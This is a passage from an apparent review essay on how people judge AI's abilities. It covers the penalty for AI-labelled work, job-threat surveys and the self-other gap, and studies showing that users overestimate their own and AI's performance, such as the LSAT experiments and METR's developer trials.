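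Meta-analyses give a better idea of when the effect changes from negative to positive. Zehnle and colleagues included many kinds of reaction to AI besides label effects, and the results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one case. They estimate that the true effect in a new study would usually lie between −1.20 and +0.78 standard deviations. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI.

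Some of this variation depends on whom the AI is compared with. The bias against AI was 0.27 standard deviations when the human alternative was an expert and practically zero when it was not. Creative writing is an exception. Most of the human "authors" in Raj and colleagues' experiments were anonymous participants in an earlier study, and readers still preferred them to AI. The bias was 0.19 standard deviations for objective tasks and 0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

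Perceived capability also matters, but it doesn't explain all of the bias. The bias was 0.53 standard deviations when studies described AI as performing worse than humans, and still 0.23 when they described the two as equal. The need for personal treatment, the other condition in Jackson Lu and colleagues' rule, may help explain the rest. The evidence for the rule is somewhat indirect, though, because MIT Sloan explains that coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study, rather than the participants whose preferences the rule is meant to explain.

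### How much of the penalty is self-image

If people mark AI down to protect their self-image, the label should make them feel threatened, and the threat should go with lower ratings. Raj and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,817 participants, who rated how far they felt their identity was under threat and how authentic the story seemed. The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of the label, *c*, into a part that runs through another judgement and a remainder, *c′*:

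c = a × b + c′

For authenticity, *a* is the label's effect on how authentic the story seems, and *b* is how strongly authenticity predicts the rating among people who saw the same label. Authenticity accounted for the penalty in both experiments, since the label's remaining effect on the rating was too small to distinguish from zero. Identity threat did not account for the penalty in either experiment.

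This is weak evidence for authenticity, because someone who dislikes a story for any reason may call it inauthentic. In other experiments in the series, the same method also linked the penalty to effort, emotion and liking for the author. When the researchers controlled for how much effort readers thought a story had taken, the AI label sometimes raised its rating. But because so many explanations pass this test, identity threat's two failures are stronger evidence against it. The main reservation is that people may not recognise wounded pride in themselves or admit to it in a survey.

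The article about AI's emotional abilities provides a second test that doesn't rely on such admissions. Santoro and Monin found that reading about AI's progress made people value distinctively human traits more, so readers who felt threatened by the article should have penalised the story labelled "AI" more. The penalty didn't detectably change among the 1,526 participants. However, if the article also made AI seem better at writing, that could have cancelled out the effect of the threat.

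Self-image therefore seems to explain little of the AI label's penalty among ordinary readers. The penalty for creative writing averages only about 6%, so self-image could account for no more than that. But most of these readers had no reputation as writers to protect, and a novelist who saw the same label might react differently.

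## Job threat and the belief that AI can do the work

The hypothesis is that workers whose jobs AI threatens deny that it can do them. A novelist who reads a good story by AI, for example, may worry about her income as well as her reputation. When people in her position insist that a machine could never do their work, others often suspect that they believe this because the alternative is too threatening. Losing a job is a different threat from losing rank among colleagues, because even the best worker in an office can lose her job if the office closes.

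Surveys seldom test this hypothesis directly. They usually ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs, which depends on more than what AI can do:

chance of losing the job to AI = chance that AI can do the work × chance that the employer then replaces the worker

How threatened workers feel depends on whether they think AI can do their work and whether they think their employer would then replace them. Only the first is a judgment about AI's capability, so a worker who feels safe isn't necessarily in denial about what AI can do. Suppose a teacher is 80% sure that AI will be able to teach her lessons, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that her school would then dismiss her. She puts her risk of losing her job this way at 4%. A copywriter who gives AI a 50% chance of matching him, and is certain that his agency would replace him if it did, puts his risk at 50%. The teacher is far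 less worried than the copywriter, even though she is more confident that AI will be able to do her work.

Good evidence of denial would show that workers in exposed jobs rate AI's ability at their own tasks lower than well-informed people with nothing at stake do, and lower than it really is. Researchers would also have to measure exposure independently of workers' feelings, for instance with an expert's score for the occupation. If they sorted workers by how threatened they feel, they would put deniers in the less exposed group, since deniers feel safe. They would also tend to find higher ratings of AI among threatened workers, the opposite of the pattern expected from denial, because anyone who thinks AI is good at their job has a reason to feel threatened by it.

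### Other people's jobs

The usual evidence for denial is the self–other gap, the tendency to expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than one's own. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of over 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, in which 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general and 24% called it a threat to their own career. The wording of the two questions probably made the gap look smaller than it is, because respondents had to think AI threatened to "significantly reduce" the availability or quality of jobs to give the first answer, but only that it "could harm" their career or job satisfaction to give the second.

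Even before ChatGPT, people saw automation as more of a threat to jobs in general than to their own. According to *Debating the Future of Work*, Pew found in 2015 that 65% of American workers expected robots and computers to take over a large share of human work, while 80% expected their own jobs to survive the next 50 years with little change. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

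Barrera-Jimenez, Arroyo-Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, asked 201 people about AI's effect on their own jobs and on other people's. Participants expected a smaller effect on their own, especially in healthcare, law and public administration. The gap was smaller in technology jobs and among people who knew more about AI. But only 31.8% expected the effect on their own job to be more positive than the effect on others'. If participants were shutting out bad news, more of them would presumably have expected a better effect as well as a smaller one. The researchers recruited participants through social media, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

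### Why the gap can be accurate

If AI were going to eliminate a quarter of all jobs, and everyone knew which ones, all workers would be right to call it a threat to jobs, but only 25% would be right to call it a threat to their own. That would be a 75-point gap, so EIG's 18-point gap doesn't need a psychological explanation. Pew's 2015 answers are harder to defend, since machines can't take over a large share of human work while four jobs in five carry on much as before. Some respondents must have been wrong about either the machines or their own jobs, but the figures don't show which.

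German employees were more accurate on average. *Debating the Future of Work* also describes a survey for the labour ministry in which 13% thought that a machine was likely to replace them, close to economists' estimate that 12% of German jobs were at risk. This average may hide errors that cancel out, because low-skilled employees faced more risk than others but did not seem correspondingly more worried.

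People also know their own work in more detail than anyone else's. An accountant knows how much of her week she spends getting missing receipts from clients, but may imagine that a radiologist just looks at pictures. She will see more obstacles to automating her job than his, and the radiologist will think the opposite. If both are right about their own jobs, at least one of them is underestimating the obstacles to automating the other's.

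The gap is not unique to AI, as EIG points out that people often rate their own situation above the economy as a whole. In Poland Insight's *AI Won’t Replace Me*, the researcher behind a Polish study says people shift the risk from AI onto more and more distant groups, and attributes this to a general way of handling uncertainty rather than to anyone's particular interests. If so, the workers with the most to lose would not necessarily show a larger gap than anyone else.

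A fairer comparison would keep the job the same. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard did this with Danish workers in occupations that ChatGPT was likely to affect. The workers thought it could halve the time an average worker in their occupation needed for about 37% of tasks, but they put the share at about 32% for themselves. The 37% estimate is high and comes from people with a lot at stake, so it counts against outright denial that AI can do some of their work.

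Differences between occupations can't explain those five points, but how workers compare themselves with others might. The workers expected greater expertise to reduce the time saved in about 38% of tasks and to increase it in only about 20%. Those who considered themselves more skilled than average therefore had a reason to expect AI to save them less time. However, saving time is not the same as replacing a worker, and the workers were unsure about roughly half of their estimates. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes a similar comparison of music workers with their colleagues and students with their peers, and its early results also point towards a gap.

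### Workers against experts

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) came closest to testing for denial, because it compared workers' beliefs with an outside measure of how easily machines could do their jobs. On average, workers underestimated their occupation's automation risk, and those in the most automatable occupations underestimated it most.

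Both denial and guessing would produce this pattern. If nobody knew their risk and everybody guessed 40%, a worker whose true risk is 70% would underestimate it by 30 points, and one whose true risk is 20% would overestimate it by 20. Guessing would explain the difference between occupations but not why the average is too low. The experts' scores are also forecasts, so errors by the experts could account for some of the disagreement.

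The workers' reaction to the scores helps separate the two explanations, because people defending a comfortable belief would have had good reason to dismiss the scores. When Lergetporer and colleagues told randomly selected workers how automatable their occupation was, those workers became more concerned about their professional future and expected more change at work. In highly automatable occupations, the share willing to take further training rose by five percentage points. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) mentions another experiment, by Golin and Rauh, in which information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain.

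Information can also reduce people's concern, as Arntz and colleagues found when they gave some of their respondents a summary of scientific findings on automation and jobs. If people worry more after reading one set of findings and less after reading another, many of them probably had no firm belief beforehand.

### Heavy users in December 2022

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a policy research group in Washington, Ford (2026) compared three explanations of the self–other gap by what each predicts for heavy users of AI. These users should know more about what AI can do than people who have only read about it. If use makes the risk to one's own job more concrete, the gap should narrow among them. If the gap comes from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true, it should widen, because heavy users have seen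 AI fail and can use those failures to reassure themselves. If the gap is a fixed habit of mind, use should make no difference.

Ford tested this on 5,145 employed adults from a Pew survey, with a model of the form

own = b₀ + b₁ × others + b₂ × heavy + b₃ × (others × heavy)

Here *own* is the probability that a worker expects AI to have a major impact on them personally. *Others* is 1 if they expect a major impact on workers generally and 0 if not, and *heavy* is 1 if they use AI several times a day or more. The sign of b₃ distinguishes between the explanations. Ford also reweighted the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, education, industry and other traits.

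| Expected impact on workers generally | Light users who expect a major impact on themselves | Heavy users who do |
|---|---|---|
| Not major | 9% | 9% |
| Major | 49% | 59% |

Among people who expected a major impact on workers generally, heavy users were therefore about 10 points more likely to expect one on themselves. Ford concludes that experience brings the matter home, and that the gap will close as more people use AI. (The paper's introduction gives the rates as 0.41 and 0.51 instead of 0.49 and 0.59. These are roughly the differences between the two rows, or b₁ for light users and b₁ + b₃ for heavy ones.)

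The survey's date undermines that reading. Ford, published in July 2026, describes heavy users as people who have watched AI tools "stumble, hallucinate" and improve. But Pew ran the survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Workers who said they used AI several times a day were presumably thinking of voice assistants, film recommendations or satnav, and few could have seen a chatbot attempt their job.

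Ford also treats a "major impact" as a concern, although a designer who expected AI to double her output would have given the same answer as one who expected it to replace her. The result also shows only the net effect of opposing influences. Some heavy users may well have persuaded themselves not to worry, while a larger number became more aware of the risk. As Ford acknowledges, heavy users may simply have had more exposed jobs, and an industry code with eleven categories can't rule this out.

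### Fear among people who use generative AI

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked how likely workers thought they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Only the last round included this question for workers who didn't use AI in their jobs, and 53% of those workers answered less than 5%, so a minority with very high answers must have pulled the average up.

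Even so, 20% is a lot, given that American workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year at 13%, which works out to about 24% over two years.

Workers in the more exposed occupations were more afraid, giving an average of 21%, compared with 16% in the less exposed ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect from denial, though denial could still have narrowed the gap.

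People who used generative AI at work also gave higher answers (25%) than those who didn't (18%). Among users in the same broad occupation and of similar age, education, race and gender, answers were 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use. Hartley and colleagues then split users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half and compared what each half used AI for.

| Task | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
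|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 19% | 13% |
| Programming | 17% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 14% | 10% |
| Writing | 34% | 49% |

Hartley and colleagues propose that workers who watch AI do a core part of their job learn that it could replace them, while those who use it to draft emails find it convenient. This is plausible, but they inferred which tasks were core instead of asking each worker, and some tasks, such as writing for a journalist, are core only in certain jobs. Fear of being replaced might also lead people to use AI, since someone who expects it to take over their occupation has good reason to learn to work with it.

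These fears have not yet shown up in employment figures. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically detectable fall in job postings up to February 2025, or rise in job losses up to late 2025, in the occupations most exposed to AI. *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a YouGov survey from the summer of 2026 in which about 3% of 1,250 workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The survey covered only people in work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

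A lack of layoffs doesn't show that workers overrate AI. Employers may be slow to replace people whose work AI can already do, and many workers in Hartley's survey were looking ahead to 2027 or 2028.

### Users who see an opportunity

Other surveys seem to show the opposite link between use and fear. In EIG's survey, workers who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that 48% of British non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security in 2025, compared with 21% of users.

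Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions. Exeter and EIG asked whether AI was a threat or an opportunity, and Hartley and colleagues asked for a probability. A programmer might think that AI has a 25% chance of costing her the job and a 75% chance of making her much better paid. She would call AI an opportunity in the first two surveys and raise the average probability in the third. People who dislike AI are also less likely to use it, which would make non-users look more fearful even if using AI had no effect on opinions.

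EIG's figures do agree with Ford's that the self–other gap narrows with AI use. Non-users were 31 points more likely than users to see AI as a threat to jobs in general, but only 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career, so the gap was about 13 points smaller among users. In Ford's analysis, however, the gap narrowed because heavy users expected more impact on themselves, while in EIG's survey it narrowed because users worried less about everybody else. A small gap can therefore go with a high or a low opinion of AI, so it is a poor measure of perceived capability.

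### Forecasts that changed few minds

Experiments can vary the threat people read about instead of measuring who already feels threatened. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

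The forecasts barely changed people's estimates. Taken together, they made people slightly more worried, but only the 2060 forecast had a clear effect by itself. Support for retraining or a universal basic income stayed about the same. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" and suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more believable than the 2026 one.

People who dismissed the near dates may have been protecting themselves, or they may have thought the forecasts were wrong. Either would leave their estimates unchanged, so telling the two apart would require checking whether workers in exposed jobs resisted the 2026 forecast more than workers in safe jobs did.

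### Managers who learned that AI replaces workers

An experiment with managers had much larger effects. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025 and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, one presented evidence that AI makes workers more productive, and one presented evidence that it replaces them. The table compares the productivity and replacement groups with the neutral group, in standard deviations.

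| Outcome | Productivity video | Job-displacement video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| Willingness to argue for AI at work | +0.11 | −0.46 |
| Plans to hire or keep staff | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Feeling that AI is more beneficial than they had thought | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| Feeling that AI is riskier than they had thought | −0.03 | +0.51 |

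A fall of 0.43 means about two in three managers who watched the displacement video planned less adoption than the average manager in the neutral group. Most of them already favoured AI at the start, which may also explain why the productivity video had so little effect.

After watching the displacement video, the managers planned for less AI. The American managers also cut their staffing plans, while the British managers' staffing plans hardly changed. The video was, if anything, evidence of AI's ability, since a system can't replace workers unless it can do at least some of their work. A manager who cared only about costs should therefore have planned for more AI and fewer staff. Merritt and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made the managers cautious about both AI and staffing.

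The fall in perceived benefits doesn't show that the managers had come to think AI less capable. They rated the statements that AI seemed more beneficial than they had previously thought and that their expectations of its productivity benefits had increased. Someone who had always thought AI very capable, and still did, would have disagreed with both. A technology can also be capable without being beneficial, especially to the people it replaces.

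The experiment is a limited test of job threat. The video was about workers in general, so the managers may have been thinking of their staff rather than themselves. They also stated their plans minutes after watching it, whereas a real decision about software might take months.

### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

In experiments published in 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people tended to prefer that somebody else's job go to another person rather than a robot, but that this preference reversed when the job was their own. Being replaced by a machine felt like less of a threat to their self-worth than being replaced by a person, although they thought it worse for their economic future. These findings suggest that workers may have less need to deny a machine's ability than one might think.

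This fits Festinger's theory of social comparison. A cashier who loses her job to a younger cashier may conclude that she wasn't good enough, but few people would conclude that after losing it to a self-service till. If replacement by a machine hurts workers' pride less, they have less reason to deny that the machine is capable. The economic threat is greater, but denying the machine's ability doesn't reduce it.

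The participants reacted to hypothetical replacements, and the results show how they felt, not what they thought a robot could do. The research was published three years before ChatGPT came out. If people now compare themselves with chatbots much as they do with other people, as Teeny argues, losing a job to a chatbot may feel more like losing it to a human rival.

### Capability and support

The threat to jobs seems to affect whether people want AI more than it affects what they think AI can do. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people expected AI to improve product quality and raise companies' profits, but few expected it to bring workers higher wages or more hiring. People could therefore oppose AI without thinking poorly of the technology. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna,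 describes experiments in Britain and the United States which show that the reaction can extend beyond AI to people's satisfaction with the political system.

Workers who feel threatened by AI tend to trust it less, according to the review *Beyond the machine*. But trust depends on whose interests a system serves as well as how well it works, so a worker can distrust AI precisely because she is confident it will do her job perfectly. Other reactions to job threat imply a belief that AI is capable. Dolan (2025), in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, reports research in which people who saw automation as a threat to their job prospects placed more value on creativity. Moving towards creative work makes sense as a way to stay employable only if one believes that machines can do the other work.

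Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers in the most automatable jobs underestimate their risk the most. This is still the best evidence that threat lowers perceived capability, but ignorance explains much of the underestimation. There is more evidence that fear and perceived capability rise together, as they seem to among the heaviest AI users in Hartley's study. This is probably because seeing AI do their work frightens people, rather than because frightened people exaggerate what it can do.

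## Why users can overrate AI and themselves

People who doubt AI often hear that they are protecting their jobs or their pride. Enthusiasts can be just as wrong, though not necessarily because they want AI to be good. In V = A − Y, a user can overrate the system (A), themselves (Y), or both.

### How a good result can mislead

Suppose the beginner from the earlier example, who translates at level 40, asks the level-80 system to translate a contract into French. It gets one clause wrong, but he doesn't know enough legal French to notice, so he rates the system at 90. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an argument by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that recognising good work takes the same skills as producing it. The problem is smaller when work is easier to check than to do. Someone who can't program can still see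 whether a program runs, though not whether it stores passwords safely.

The beginner may also come to see the translation as his own work and believe that he now translates at 80. His verdict on the system is then 90 − 80 = +10, when it should be +40. Koch describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students that suggests how large such a mistake could be. Students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than other students once the tutor was gone. Anyone who judged their own ability by their practice results would have greatly overestimated it. People who overrate themselves can also use AI too little. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken.

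Finally, the translation reads smoothly and arrives in seconds, which the beginner may take as a sign of quality. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. Koch also describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

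Human projection can also lead people to use AI too much, but it affects what they expect of tasks they haven't tried. The mistakes described here happen when people look at finished work.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The best-known experiments on this subject are in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), by a team led by Aalto University in Finland. The researchers gave Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants using ChatGPT had to send it at least one message per problem. At the end, everyone estimated how many they had solved correctly. In the second study, the researchers also promised a bonus for an accurate estimate, although they paid everyone the full £0.50.

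| Group | Participants | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT clearly helped, although participants in both studies scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT alone (13.65). The promise of a bonus did not make their estimates more accurate.

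In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with it. This doesn't support the headline of an announcement from HIIT, a Finnish research institute, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Counting errors instead gives the headline some support. Participants with ChatGPT got 6.7 problems wrong on average and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, so they allowed for 43% of their errors. Those without it allowed for 62%. By this measure, ChatGPT made people less aware of their mistakes, but mainly because they made fewer mistakes while still overestimating their scores by the same amount.

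Participants in the first study also estimated how they would score without AI and how ChatGPT would score without them. They put their own score at 11.6 both before and after the task, so there is no sign that they credited ChatGPT's work to their own skill. Their estimate of ChatGPT's score rose from 16.5 to 17.7. The answers vary more than a 20-point scale allows, so a few participants must have entered numbers above 20, but the estimate also rose in the groups without such answers.

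Similar people without AI scored about 9.5, so participants seem to have overrated themselves by about two points and ChatGPT by about four. They therefore rated ChatGPT about six points above themselves, when the actual gap was about four. They would have had trouble noticing ChatGPT's mistakes, since many of them could not have solved those problems themselves. When describing how they had used ChatGPT, 59% said they relied heavily on its answers.

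*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found little sign that using AI inflates people's opinion of themselves. Its 704 participants, most of whom had worked with AI, predicted their scores on a final test. On average they guessed too low whether or not they had used AI, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Reich and Teeny's finding that people felt more creative after seeing work labelled "AI" is compatible with this, because those people were comparing themselves with a writer they thought was weak.

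### Low scorers and AI literacy

In most research without AI, people who do badly on a test overestimate their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether it survives the use of ChatGPT with a model that can be written, in simplified form, as

actual share correct = Φ(θ)

perceived share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is a person's skill at the task, *b* is the general tendency to overestimate, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The last term, σ, reflects how poorly people judge their own skill. If σ is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount. If σ is greater than 1, people's estimates bunch together, so low scorers overestimate more than high scorers.

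The fitted values were *b* = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for 3,543 people who had taken the test without AI in an earlier study, and *b* = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for the first ChatGPT group.

| Actual score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 13.8 | 13.2 | 16.5 |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates by 2.6 points and the strong one underestimates by 0.6. With ChatGPT, both overestimate by about three points. The second study also found a σ close to 1 for people using ChatGPT.

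HIIT reports that the Dunning–Kruger effect "vanishes" with AI, but the raw scores support this less clearly. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Chance explains some of that gap, because unlucky people end up in the lowest group, and the statistical model is meant to allow for this. A bigger problem is that a score obtained with ChatGPT is a poor measure of the user's own skill. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 13 or 14 regardless of their skill at logic. Fernandes and colleagues did not test the same people without AI, so they can't tell whether less skilled users misjudge AI-assisted work more than skilled users do.

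The link between AI literacy and overestimation is also weak. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, which explains only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants' ratings of their practical skill with AI had no clear link with overestimation in either study. Because participants rated their own literacy, someone who habitually thinks well of themselves would have claimed both more knowledge and a higher score.

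### Reasoning that reads well

The team has since repeated the task with newer AI models. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT problems and varied whether they saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or the full reasoning followed by the answer.

| What participants saw | Actual score out of 10 | Estimated score |
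|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Summary and answer | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.5 | 7.9 |

Participants in every group overestimated their scores, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. They found the AI more interesting and exciting when they saw its reasoning, and those who found it more appealing overestimated more. Fernandes and colleagues think this supports the idea that people treat a fluent exchange as evidence of good work.

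However, showing the reasoning hardly changed people's estimates. Overestimation was greatest among people who saw the full reasoning because their scores were lower. The reasoning may not have caused the lower scores, because that group also used a different AI model and had to press a button to see its answer. Thinking they had done well may also have made people enjoy the exchange more. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with longer explanations are better evidence that fluency misleads people.

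The AI got only five of the ten problems right because the researchers had deliberately included some it would get wrong. Participants who assumed it would do as well as usual may have had a fair idea of its general ability but been given an unrepresentative set of problems.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them with work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they regularly worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. They still believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

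Suppose a programmer finished a task in 119 minutes with AI and thought AI had saved 20% of the time. The programmer would believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, but the trial suggests it would have taken 100. Programmers could see how long a task took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. Even if AI made no difference to speed, the programmers overestimated its benefit by about 20 percentage points. The slowdown also does not apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI significantly shortened the time 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task.

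METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but the true saving was probably larger than these figures suggest. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

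*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. Adjusting for the missing people and tasks raises this to about 20%, but the adjustment deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models make programmers materially faster, though it warns that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable figure. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of AI, but it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

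### What reports of time savings can show

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for value was lower, with AI making their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

Both answers can be accurate. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that AI doesn't affect and 10 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have made the charts without AI, and if they are worth no more than 10 hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week hasn't increased.

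METR has reason to think some of the answers were too high. It looked closely at seven people who had each given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. In the two cases where it could examine published work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Knowing about the tendency to overestimate may help people correct for it, or METR's staff may overcorrect.

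The survey can't show how much technical workers in general benefit, because METR recruited many participants through its own contacts and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Subtracting the 40-point error found in 2025 wouldn't correct the answers either, because that figure came from 16 programmers using older tools.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a more representative survey of 1,106 American workers, conducted in July with a probability panel. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of tasks where it did most or all of it. They said about one in six tasks took longer than before. They were evidently willing to say when AI hadn't saved them time, so their answers don't seem uncritically enthusiastic.

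The difference between 37% and 53% doesn't show that people would save more time by handing more work to AI, because they may already give it the tasks it does best. An increase in time on a task also doesn't mean that AI is slow, because workers may be doing the task more thoroughly or more often.

Workers also said they used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI points out that this doesn't directly measure quality. People who can't recognise an error won't correct it, so the beginner who missed the bad clause in his contract would have reported that the translation needed no changes.

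Self-reports are still the simplest way to find out what people use AI for and whether they believe it helps. If people misjudge all tasks to a similar degree, self-reports may also show which tasks seem to benefit more. But a worker's estimate of time saved always includes a guess about how long the task would have taken without AI. To check that guess, researchers need comparable tasks done without AI, which are harder to get when people refuse to work without it.

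### Eager to use AI, but less impressed by its ability

Overrating AI is also different from wanting to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests rather than self-ratings. Their studies generally found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, although 64% of the 301 people they asked online predicted the opposite.

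Among 234 American students, those with ten more correct answers than others on a 25-question test were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI for written assignments. In another study of 401 people, those who knew less about AI reported using it more over the previous six months.

Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand how it works. A study of 1,000 people measured this sense of magic alongside other possible reasons. The table shows how each rating changed with each extra correct answer on a 17-question test.

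| Rating | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 |

People who knew less about AI were more willing to adopt it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. So their enthusiasm can't come from a higher opinion of its ability. They may be more in awe of AI without expecting better results from it.

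If this explanation is right, the pattern should depend on the task, because AI seems less magical doing a calculation than telling a joke. In a study of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were keener than others to have it do tasks that seemed to call for human qualities, such as emotion or humour. The pattern reversed for other tasks. Participants who clicked at random could also have produced some of this reversal, because they would score badly on the knowledge test and give middling answers to everything else. They would then look unusually keen on AI for tasks where most people prefer a human, and unusually reluctant where most prefer AI.

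Tully and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries is less convincing as evidence about individuals. Enthusiasm for AI was greater in countries with lower scores for AI expertise, but the scores drew on things like AI-related job titles and programming activity, which can be common in a country where most people know little about AI.

These results and those from Aalto, where people who claimed more technical understanding of AI were more overconfident, can both be true. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, while the Aalto team measured how accurately people judged their results after using it. Everyone in the Aalto ChatGPT groups had to use the system, whether or not they wanted to. The two teams also measured literacy differently, and someone who claims to understand AI may do badly on a test about it. For example, an engineer could be reluctant to let AI write a wedding speech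 and still overestimate how well she had done on logic problems with its help.

### Whether enthusiasts have something to defend

Someone who has built a career on AI, or spent months learning to use it, has a motive to believe it works. The average programmers in SimanTov-Nachlieli's study may have supported an AI tool partly because they hoped to catch up, but that doesn't show that enthusiasts overrate AI's ability in order to protect their self-image or justify their investment.

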